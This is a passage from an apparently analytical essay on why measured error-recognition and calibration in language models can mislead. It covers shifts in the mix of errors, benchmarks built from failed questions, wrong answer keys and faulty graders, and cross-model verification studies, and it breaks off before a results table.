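Nine months later, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* still cited the paradox as a finding about self-correction, without mentioning that the strong model's rate came from five corrected errors.

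### Counting the answers that get worse

Li gave the models only wrong solutions to correct, so a model could change every answer without penalty, though in ordinary use it would spoil correct answers by doing so. *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, had five models review all their answers. They fixed 233 wrong answers and spoiled 342 correct ones. Conceptual errors made up 24% of the successful fixes and calculation errors 25%, which is some evidence against the idea that models can fix only shallow errors on review. Comparing how often models fix each kind would also require knowing how many of each they started with.

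Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, recorded changes in both directions for five newer models. The strongest was Gemini Pro (version 3 on the first three tests below and 2.5 on the last). The others were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. From their results one can calculate the share of wrong answers each model fixed and the share of right answers it spoiled:

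| Test | Errors fixed, four weaker models | Errors fixed, Gemini Pro | Right answers spoiled, four weaker models | Right answers spoiled, Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a logical formula | 50–74% | 100% | 0–6% | 0% |
| Hard reasoning, open-ended | 14–24% | 9% | 7–25% | 0.5% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 11–27% | 25% | 8–38% | 3% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 10–19% | 16% | 52–77% | 27% |

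These results show no consistent tendency for a stronger model to fix a smaller share of its errors. Gemini Pro fixed the largest share on the logical formulas, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, although only 3% of its answers there were wrong at first. It fixed the smallest share on the open-ended reasoning questions, but it also changed almost no right answers to wrong ones, so it may simply have been less likely to change any answer.

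### How a change in the mix lowers the flag rate

Li's evidence is thin, but the basic idea could still be right. If a stronger model's errors are a harder set, its flag rate can fall even when it is just as good as before at recognising each kind of error.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. On 700, the only likely mistake is a slip, and models flag 80% of their slips. On the other 300, the likely mistake is a misunderstanding, and models flag only 20% of those. A weak model gets 30% of the first group and 60% of the second wrong. A strong model gets 2% of the first and 20% of the second wrong.

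| | Weak model | Strong model | Strong model with better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 210 | 14 | 14 |
| Misunderstandings | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Share of slips flagged | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of misunderstandings flagged | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Overall flag rate | 52% | 31% | 37% |
| Silent errors | 186 | 51 | 46 |

The overall flag rate is an average of the rates for the two kinds, weighted by how common each kind is:

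flag rate = (share of errors that are slips × flag rate for slips) + (share that are misunderstandings × flag rate for misunderstandings).

Slips make up 54% of the weak model's errors but 19% of the strong model's. That change alone lowers the flag rate from 52% to 31%.

In the last column, the strong model flags a larger share of each kind of error than the weak one does, but a smaller share of its errors overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. To match the weak model's overall rate of 52%, the strong model would have to flag all its slips and 41% of its misunderstandings, which is twice the weak model's rate for misunderstandings.

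The strong model is much safer to use. If both models flag 5% of their right answers, 24% of the weak model's unflagged answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's.

Measures that don't depend on the number of errors can't solve this problem. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, d′ falls from 1.70 for the weak model to 1.16 for the strong one, because d′ pools all wrong answers. Comparing the models on the same mix of errors helps. If the strong model in the last column had the weak model's proportions of slips and misunderstandings, the share of its errors that it flags would rise from 37% to 60%, above the weak model's share.

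This remedy requires sorting errors into kinds without relying on the model's own assessment of them. It may also correct for only part of the effect, because some slips are harder to spot than others, and the strong model's 14 may be the hardest of the original 210.

The flag rate doesn't have to fall as models improve. If the strong model had cut both kinds of error by 80%, the mix and the flag rate would have stayed the same. If it had mainly stopped misunderstanding questions, the flag rate would have risen. The argument holds only if models tend to lose their recognisable errors first. That needs evidence, but there is some reason to expect it, because the knowledge that helps a model notice an error often helps it avoid the error too, as Kruger and Dunning argued about people.

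### Evidence that the mix changes

The closest real counterpart to the example is *Too Consistent to Detect*, a study by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025). They took science and trivia questions that a model had got wrong and had the model answer each one 15 more times. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

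The researchers then tested how well different methods separated each kind of error from right answers. These are the average AUROCs for four mid-sized models on both sets of questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
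| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The drop for agreement between answers follows from the definition of a self-consistent error, which is one where all the answers agree. Token probability has a similar problem, because a model that always gives the same answer usually assigns it a high probability. The second and fourth rows are better evidence. Together with the counts, they imply that an ordinary test of error recognition would give larger models lower scores than smaller ones, even if each kind of error were just as easy to recognize in both.

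The pattern may not extend to harder questions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a consistent part (bias) and a part that varies between attempts (variance):

error = bias² + variance.

They measured variance as a share of total error in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. On easy questions, that share fell as the models got larger, so the remaining errors became more consistent, as Tan and colleagues also found. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Errors that vary are usually easier to catch, because answering the question again may produce a different answer. So if stronger models miss more of their errors on very hard questions, a shift toward consistent errors may not be the reason.

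The newest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Each model answered every question six times. Another model classified the wrong answers and found 132 cases in which a model had slipped while carrying out a simple text procedure. The five smallest models accounted for 111 of these cases (84%) but only 59% of all wrong answers. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different one, which should be about as easy to notice as an error can be. Most of the errors outside these 132 cases came from misreading images.

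Studies that sort errors by topic give less consistent results. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, collected 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models and had GPT-4o, one of the 15, label them all, including its own. Misunderstanding the problem accounted for 11.9% of GPT-3.5's errors but 4.8% of errors by o1-mini, a later and stronger model. That share also fell from 13.6% in the smallest Llama 3.1 model to 8.6% in the largest, though Li's labels suggest the opposite trend. Failing to think through boundary conditions (special cases at the edge of a problem), by contrast, made up 2.3% of GPT-4o's errors and didn't appear among GPT-3.5's.

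A label such as "misunderstanding" is therefore a poor guide to whether an error is hard to recognise. Whether the model repeats the error is a better guide, and researchers can measure that without judging what went wrong.

### Errors that survive the model's own checks

Many current models check their work while reasoning, before they answer. When a model finds and fixes a mistake, it never reaches the final answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) notes that a model's own final errors are by definition ones it left uncorrected. A test that starts from those errors leaves out the mistakes the model corrected.

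The effect can be large. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in its drafts. Half are slips, which it recognises 80% of the time, and half are misunderstandings, which it recognises 20% of the time. If it didn't check its drafts before answering, it would flag 50 of the 100 errors when asked about them afterwards.

Now suppose the model checks each draft and fixes every error it recognises. Ten slips and 40 misunderstandings remain. If a second check can only find the same errors as the first, the flag rate drops to zero, because the model has already fixed those. If the second check is independent of the first, it catches eight slips and eight misunderstandings, a flag rate of 32%. Real models are probably somewhere in between. In either case, the model that checks its work looks worse at recognising errors, even though it has already caught half of its original errors.

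Some studies suggest that stronger models catch some of their mistakes before answering. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 gained little from extra rounds of correction, and attributed this to checking the model already does while solving a problem. Stav and colleagues suggest the same reason for Gemini Pro's small gains. But a model that starts with few errors also has little to gain, and neither study counted the mistakes the models caught before answering.

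Results from Kelly and colleagues allow a more direct test, because they ran the same models with different amounts of reasoning. They report how often a single attempt succeeds and how often at least one of four attempts does. From these one can work out how often an error repeats:

chance that three more attempts also fail, after one failure = (share of questions where four attempts all fail) ÷ (share of single attempts that fail).

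| Model | Failed attempts, little reasoning | Chance that three more fail | Failed attempts, most reasoning | Chance that three more fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5.1% | 41% | 2.2% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 6.9% | 46% | 2.7% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 9.1% | 48% | 4.4% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 21.8% | 62% | 14.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20.7% | 66% | 8.3% | 66% |

With little reasoning, fewer than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures would repeat on each of the next three attempts, compared with nearly all of them with more reasoning. The extra reasoning removed the occasional mistakes and left about a dozen questions that the model almost always gets wrong.

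Among the 15 models that did best on the test, the chance of repeating a failure rose by at least four percentage points with extra reasoning in nine, barely changed in three and fell in three. In two of the three where it fell, extra reasoning hadn't improved accuracy, so it hadn't left a smaller, harder set of errors. These figures show that the errors left after more reasoning are usually a different set and more likely to recur. They don't measure whether a model flags its errors, and reasoning involves more than checking.

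The trend is much weaker across different models. At their highest settings, 17 of the 18 models had repeat rates between 52% and 71%, and the rates did not rise steadily from weaker to stronger models. The exception was GPT-6.2 Astra.

How much extra reasoning helps depends on the kind of question too. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model gets all 16 attempts right, four on each of four similar questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from little reasoning to more, its rate rose from 55% to 98% on maths and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on tasks that involve reading an image. Thinking for longer may not help if the model has already misread the image, for example by miscounting the mugs in it.

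### Tests built from questions that models failed

The people who write a test can also select for hard errors, by building it from questions that earlier models got wrong.

Suppose a model is always 90% confident. It faces 900 ordinary questions, which it gets right 90% of the time, and 100 trick questions that look just as easy, which it gets right 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 82%, so it is overconfident by eight points. A researcher then builds a test from the questions it got wrong and runs the model again:

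| Questions in the test | Number | Share that are tricks | Accuracy on a new attempt | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 82% | 8 points |
| Failed once | 180 | 50% | 50% | 40 points |
| Failed twice | 90 | 90% | 18% | 72 points |

The model's confidence and ability are the same in every row. Each round of selection removes most of the ordinary questions and keeps most of the trick questions, so confident mistakes make up a growing share of what is left.

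*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a set of 2,500 expert questions, went through a strict version of this process. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. All the models had to get a question wrong if it had an exact answer, and all but one had to get it wrong if it was multiple-choice. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

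In the first results, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right with a calibration error of 89 points, and o1 got 8.0% right with an error of 83. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design. They treat the calibration errors as a sign of hallucination, but the way the questions were selected inflates those errors too, because even a model that was well calibrated on the original questions will look overconfident once the ones it got right are removed.

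Selection explains only part of the models' overconfidence. Many questions on Humanity's Last Exam are obviously obscure, unlike the trick questions in the invented example, which looked easy. One is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. A model with good judgment would have lowered its confidence on such questions. With accuracy near zero, calibration errors of 80 to 90 points mean that these models mostly didn't. Grok 2, which contributors didn't use for screening, did about as badly as GPT-4o, with 3.0% right and a calibration error of 87 points. The results are good evidence that models in early 2025 failed to notice how hard these questions were, but we can't infer much from them about how often the same models would be confidently wrong on ordinary questions.

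Humanity's First Exam used a milder filter. Its writers kept a question if five models, trying it four times each, failed at least once in the 20 attempts. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models got wrong. Later they removed questions that people found difficult, that were ambiguous, or that had wrong answers. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 came out after they had finished collecting questions, and the five best got 96% to 98% right.

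Kelly and colleagues caution that the questions expose models' blind spots and don't represent everyday use. One blind spot is the altered riddle. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A model is unlikely to have low confidence in an answer it has seen many times, so a test with many questions like this will produce many confident errors.

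They also recorded how often models expressed doubt or offered alternatives when they were wrong. Anthropic's models did so in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14%, and OpenAI's, which took the top two places, in 7%. These figures don't establish that the best models are least aware of their mistakes, because the researchers didn't label the right answers for doubt and so can't tell whether any of the models expressed it more often when wrong. Anthropic's models may recognise more of their errors, or they may just hedge more about everything.

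## Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

Some of the answers that researchers count as a model's errors are correct. The answer key may be wrong, or the grading program may reject a correct answer because of its wording. A good model will usually be confident in such an answer, so researchers will count it as a silent error.

These false errors matter more as models improve, because wrong answer keys stay wrong while the number of real errors falls.

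### What a few wrong keys do to the results

Suppose 3% of a test's recorded answers are wrong, and a model's own wrong answers never happen to match them. A model that is truly right 70% of the time makes 30 real errors per 100 questions. It also gives right answers to about two questions with wrong keys, so about 6.5% of its apparent errors are false. A model that is truly right 98% of the time makes two real errors and nearly three false ones, so about 60% of its apparent errors are false. If k is the share of wrong keys and a is the model's true accuracy,

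share of apparent errors that are false = (k × a) ÷ (1 − a + k × a).

Because a false error is a right answer, the model flags it only as often as it flags its other right answers:

measured flag rate = (share real × true flag rate) + (share false × false-alarm rate).

The table applies this to the imagined model that always flags 60% of its real errors and 5% of its right answers, and has a true AUROC of 0.775:

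| True accuracy | Share of apparent errors that are false | Measured flag rate | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.5% | 56% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 21% | 48% | 0.72 |
| 98% | 60% | 27% | 0.61 |
| 99.5% | 86% | 13% | 0.54 |

The measured flag rate falls from 56% to 27% between the first and third rows, although the model recognises its errors just as well. AUROC falls too, because some of its comparisons are now between a right answer marked wrong and another right answer, and the model can only perform at chance on those.

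Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grading errors unrelated to confidence can pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour one confidence measure over another. That is reassuring when comparing confidence measures on the same answers, but not when comparing models, because the pull is stronger for the more accurate model.

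A rate of 3% is realistic. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. The rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches. People checked only the labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious, so the study missed any wrong labels the algorithm didn't flag.

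Wrong keys might even explain the gap Li found on school maths problems, where DeepSeek-Chat flagged 57% of its 30 errors and GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its 168. If ten of the 500 keys were wrong and both models flagged 5% of their right answers, about ten of DeepSeek's apparent errors and about seven of GPT-3.5's would be right answers. DeepSeek would then have flagged about 81% of its real errors, and GPT-3.5 about 85%.

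The drop may be smaller in practice. If a question is ambiguous, a good model may notice and express doubt, so it would flag more than 5% of these false errors. A model can also agree with a wrong key. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image classifiers reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones, probably because they had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. A language model that has seen a test's answers in training might also reproduce the wrong ones.

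### A result that depended on the grader

Cacioli compared four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions, at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer.

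The first version of the paper, from March 2026, used the M-ratio, which isn't properly defined for open-ended questions. In mid-July Cacioli replaced it with a measure of how much confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness, and the direction of the difference between models reversed. The new version reported that on TriviaQA, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00. Cacioli interpreted this cautiously and suggested that the better models' remaining errors might simply be harder to detect.

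Even without a grading problem, this was weak evidence. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and two of those give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.08. The two least accurate models, Mistral and the Llama base model, scored 42.7% and 42.8%, a difference of about five questions out of 5,000. If their order had been reversed, the correlation would have been −0.80, with a p-value of 0.33. The paper also reported the same ordering on Natural Questions, but two of the models had swapped places there.

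At the end of July, Cacioli published a correction. The original grader accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or closely resembled one, character by character, so a model that replied with a full sentence could name the right person and still get no credit. The grader had marked 53% of one model's right answers wrong, and 26% of another's. The corrected grader also accepts longer answers that contain a listed one. Under the corrected grading, the rank correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions.

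Mistral's scores changed most. The table averages the informativeness scores for the four TriviaQA topics that appear in both July versions (history, arts, geography and science):

| Model | Accuracy, old grader | Informativeness, old grader | Informativeness, corrected grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 54.3% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
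| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Random errors in an answer key make a model's confidence look less informative, but this grader made Mistral's confidence look more informative. This is probably because Mistral's confidence and the grader's verdicts were both related to answer length, so confidence could predict which answers the grader would mark wrong, even when they were right.

Santilli and colleagues show that any such shared bias distorts AUROC systematically. They tested seven grading methods on four models and four question sets. Answer length alone was a competitive confidence signal when the grader compared an answer's wording with the key, but it ranked last when another language model did the grading. Language-model graders also agreed best with people on 450 hand-checked answers. But if the same model both grades the answers and supplies the confidence, its mistakes in the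 two roles may coincide.

The corrected results still contain grading errors. People checked another 630 answers from seven models without knowing which model had written them, and found that 18.4% of the answers the corrected grader still rejected were right. This rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4. Suppose two models both have a true AUROC of 0.80, but 12% of one model's apparent errors are actually right answers, compared with 29% of the other's. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the models' confidence, the measured AUROCs would be 0.76 and 0.71. A difference of that size could easily change the ranking of closely matched models.

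Cacioli now says that accuracy doesn't predict how informative a model's confidence is. That slightly overstates the evidence, since correlations of −0.80 on one test and 0.00 on the other, across four models, can't rule out a real link. Gemma's confidence was still the least informative on both tests. But the correction does show that the original pattern came largely from the grader.

### Flawed questions on hard tests

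Wrong keys are probably most common on the hardest tests, where few people can check the answers. Keeping only questions that current models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did, makes this worse. A question with a wrong key almost always passes such a screen, because even a model that solves it is marked wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempted questions had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would have made up 16% of the 13,000 that went on to human review.

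Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. Some of the revisions affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score. On the text questions whose wording or answer they changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 points to 28. For all seven models with published figures, the fall in calibration error matched the rise in accuracy to within about three points. This is what we would expect if the models' confidence barely changed and only the marking did.

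On the full set of text questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 points to 36. So bad questions caused some of its apparent overconfidence, but most of it remained. The unsettled questions may account for some of the rest.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review questions from six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 of 308 error cases (63%) to flaws in the question or its recorded answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model.

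Some of the mistakes in the keys and grading were obvious. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number. Another question asked for a ratio that can't be negative, but its key was −√2. A third asked how long an electron took to reach a detector without giving any distance or timing. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the answer couldn't be determined, and the grader marked it wrong. A study of error recognition would have counted that reply as a mistake, even though the model had correctly noticed the problem.

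The 63% combines two kinds of audit. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, two sets of research-level questions, the physicists reviewed every question they had selected, whether or not a model had got it wrong. For the other four benchmarks, they reviewed only the 250 questions on which the grader had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. They blamed the question or its answer key for 143 of these rejections, the grader for 95 and the model for 12, or 5%.

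That 5% probably underestimates the share of apparent errors that are real. On two of the four benchmarks, a question entered the audit only if the model had failed it up to five times in a row. This rule selects for wrong keys, because a wrong key causes a failure every time, while a model may make a real error on only some attempts. The reviewers also blamed the question whenever it was flawed, even if the model's reasoning was wrong too.

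Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and labeled 56 of them differently, and a third review settled those. Most of the disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader, which doesn't affect the count of real errors. But in 22 cases one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't, which is more than the 12 real errors in the final count.

The models' scores before and after the audit give another estimate. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers started with 202 questions and kept 116. One can work out how many questions each model fails on a typical attempt, and compare that with how many of the retained questions it fails:

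| Model | Questions failed, of the original 202 | Questions failed, of the 116 retained | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 107 | 25 | 23% |
| Fable 5 | 107 | 28 | 26% |
| Kimi K3 | 107 | 32 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 119 | 41 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 138 | 57 | 41% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 153 | 71 | 46% |

By this estimate, nearly a quarter of GPT-5.6-Sol's apparent errors were on questions that remained after the audit, compared with almost half of Qwen's. This pattern is expected when some answer keys are wrong, since bad questions make up the largest share of apparent errors for the best models. But part of the trend comes from the audit, because the researchers removed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed.

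### The real errors that remain

Some of the best models' remaining errors are real mistakes rather than faults in the test. Before 2025, developers often assumed that the remaining errors on older tests, where models scored around 95%, were all due to faults in the tests, and stopped using them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this assumption by cleaning samples from 15 such tests. They called the results "platinum benchmarks", meaning tests clean enough for a perfect score to be possible.

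They inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong, corrected wrong keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. The share of apparent errors that came from the test itself varied enormously:

| Test | Share of apparent errors caused by flaws in the test |
|---|---|
| Questions about a short passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 82% |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 77% |
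| Multi-step school maths (GSM8K) | 48% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winograd) | 10% |
| High-school maths (MMLU) | 5% |

Real errors remained on most of the cleaned tests. OpenAI's o1, the most reliable model, still missed two of 274 school maths problems and five of 195 pronoun questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by six seats per bus to get 737, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on about 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually named the first, sometimes right after stating the correct order.

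These models are old, but newer ones still make simple mistakes. Kelly and colleagues recorded 5,552 wrong answers from 18 models on their cleaned test of easy questions. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. They counted refusals, cut-off responses and technical faults separately from wrong answers. A study that counts those as errors too will include failures where the model gave no answer to be confident about.

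### Cleaning only the disagreements

Checking every question on a test takes a lot of work, so researchers usually check only those on which strong models disagree with the answer key. This quickly finds many errors in the key, but it can bias the results in favour of those models.

If a model makes the same mistake as the key, the grader marks its answer right and nobody looks at it again. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their count of flawed questions as a lower bound. The missed errors may well be confident ones, since the model shares a misconception with the person who wrote the question. If a weaker model gives the right answer, the grader marks it wrong.

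Reviewing only the questions a model consistently fails can miss many flawed ones. Physicists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and found flaws in 30. Before this audit, GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all four attempts on only 14 questions. If the physicists had reviewed only those 14, they would have missed at least 16 of the flawed questions.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and blame the question when the model is wrong. This is more likely if they see a persuasive answer first. In the audit of the 250 rejected answers, reviewers saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by AI. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, Ansari and colleagues used a better safeguard, asking reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. Experts can still introduce new errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their questions with an earlier expert review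 and found one disagreement, where the expert had replaced a correct key with a wrong one.

The worst approach for a study of error recognition would be to treat a model's confidence as evidence that the answer key is wrong. Suppose a model makes 20 real errors on 1,000 questions and flags 12 of them. If reviewers wrongly excuse four of the eight unflagged errors because the model seemed sure, its measured flag rate rises from 60% (12 of 20) to 75% (12 of 16). To avoid this, reviewers need to check a random sample of the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong, without seeing the model's confidence.

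## Whether an error is hard for every checker or only for its author

A model that reviews its own answers is both writer and checker. If a newer model flags fewer of its errors, it may have become a worse checker, or it may make errors that any checker would miss. A study of self-checking can't separate these explanations, because the writer and the checker change together from one model to the next.

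In a crossed design, every model checks every model's answers. Suppose a weak and a strong model each check both sets of wrong answers and flag these shares of them:

| | Weak model's errors | Strong model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak checker | 60% | 30% |
| Strong checker | 80% | 50% |

When each model checks its own answers, the flag rate falls from 60% for the weak model to 50% for the strong one. The full table shows that the strong model is the better checker, flagging errors in both sets 20 points more often than the weak model does. But the strong model's errors are harder to catch, and both models flag them 30 points less often than the weak model's errors.

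The design can also reveal models' blindness to their own errors. If each model flagged ten points fewer of its own errors, the 60% and 50% would become 50% and 40%, and the other two figures would stay the same. The models would then flag 45% of their own errors on average and 55% of each other's, whereas both averages in the table are 55%. Equal blindness in both models would lower the rates at which they flag their own errors by the same amount, so blindness could explain a falling flag rate only if it grew with capability.

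### Fifteen models that check one another

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 14 open models of 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, both to answer questions and to check answers. They took 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions from 12 benchmarks, and had each model answer every question 64 times. From each set of 64 they picked eight answers, half of them wrong where possible, for all 15 models to check. Each checker saw the question and the answer but not the answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

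Strong models make most of their errors on hard questions, while weak models make errors on questions of every difficulty. To compare the 15 answer-writing models fairly, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once in its 64 attempts. For each problem, they randomly picked one wrong answer per model, and they averaged the results over eight such picks.

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger writer. The pattern was the same in all three subject areas and for nearly every checker. It also appeared in further tests with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and with different instructions to the checker.

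The checker and the problems were the same in both cases, so the checker's flag rate fell by three-quarters only because a different model wrote the answers. A flag rate can therefore fall entirely because the errors are more plausible, without the checker getting any worse.

Part of the drop may arise because the checkers are less likely to reject any answer from a stronger writer. They also accepted more of the stronger writers' right answers, and nearly all of the strongest writer's. A well-organised solution may be more convincing whether or not it is right. If Qwen2.5-72B had wrongly rejected 20% of Llama's right solutions and 1.2% of Qwen3-32B's, its d′ would have been the same for both writers.

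Wrong answer keys may also contribute, because problems with wrong keys easily pass the researchers' filter, and many of the strong writer's "errors" on them are correct answers. If 2% of the maths problems had wrong keys and a third of all problems passed the filter, about 6% of those that passed would have wrong keys. That could explain a few points of the 51-point gap, but not most of it.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of mistake strong writers make. They had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for surface-level flaws, meaning self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. These flaws were rarer in stronger writers' wrong answers. In the researchers' examples, a strong writer overlooks something early, such as one of the possible cases, and then reasons consistently to a wrong result.

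This is better evidence than Li had for the idea that stronger models make deeper errors. But GPT-4.1-mini is itself a checker, and it may have missed flaws in the more polished solutions. Counting the flaws also doesn't prove that checkers catch errors because of them.

The strong writers' errors were hard for both weak and strong checkers. GPT-4o was clearly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B for filtering a weak writer's maths solutions, but its advantage shrank as the writers got stronger, because both checkers missed more of their errors.

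As a result, filtering helps weaker writers more. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o discarded the solutions it judged wrong, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Hard questions and skilled checkers

Zhou and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 15 models. As questions got harder, checkers rejected a larger share of right answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend.

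This is probably because checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution 39% of the time.

Suppose a checker always works this way and rejects any answer that differs from its own. Then

false-alarm rate = chance that the checker gets the question wrong,

flag rate = 1 − chance that the checker makes the same mistake as the writer.

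When a model checks its answers by solving each problem again and comparing the results, harder questions directly raise the false-alarm rate. The flag rate can stay high, because two wrong solutions to an open-ended maths problem often differ. But the model misses any error it repeats, which is why the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied are so hard to catch.

When a question has only a few options, two wrong answers often match. Suppose a question has three options, and the checker always picks one of the two wrong ones at random and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every right answer but only half of the wrong ones, so its average accuracy on the two kinds of answer is 25%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Zhou and colleagues found checkers doing worse than chance on hard reasoning questions, and they explain it in much the same way.

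Unlike the other checkers, two Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode rejected more of the wrong answers on easier problems than on harder ones. Harder questions may also lower the flag rate for checkers like these, which are now common. The thinking models also rejected fewer of the stronger writers' errors, as the other checkers did.

Models that are better at solving problems are usually better at checking them, but how much better depends on the difficulty. The researchers measured checking skill as the average of two shares, right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected:

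| Share of attempts that succeed | How checking skill changes as solving ability rises |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Levels off at around 65% on maths, and barely changes in the other subjects |
| 40–50% (medium) | Rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | Rises steadily until the checker solves about 90% of the problems, then steeply |

On maths problems where 20–30% of attempts succeeded, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a checking score of about 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their checking scores differed by about ten points. A model that can solve a problem can still miss a subtle flaw in a solution it didn't write.

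A stronger model is usually a better checker, but its checking improves least on hard questions, where most of its remaining errors are likely to be.

### The same error in a model's own text and in a user's message

Zhou's study presented each answer to the checker as the work of an unnamed AI assistant, even when the checker had written it, so it doesn't test whether a model misses errors in text it treats as its own.

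*Self-Correction Bench*, by Ken Tsui, comes closer to testing this. It places the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Tsui tested 14 open models without extended reasoning, and scored them on how often they reached the right final answer despite the error. The formula is

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors fixed in the model's own text) ÷ (share fixed in a user's message).

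If a model fixes 80% of the errors in users' messages and 20% of the same errors in its own text, its blind spot is 75%. If it fixes none of the errors in users' messages, the blind spot counts as zero.

The errors came from three sources. Some were wrong answers to trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. Others were mistakes that GPT-4.1 had planted in solutions to school maths problems, and the rest were genuine mistakes from solutions written by language models. These are the average shares of errors that the 14 models fixed:

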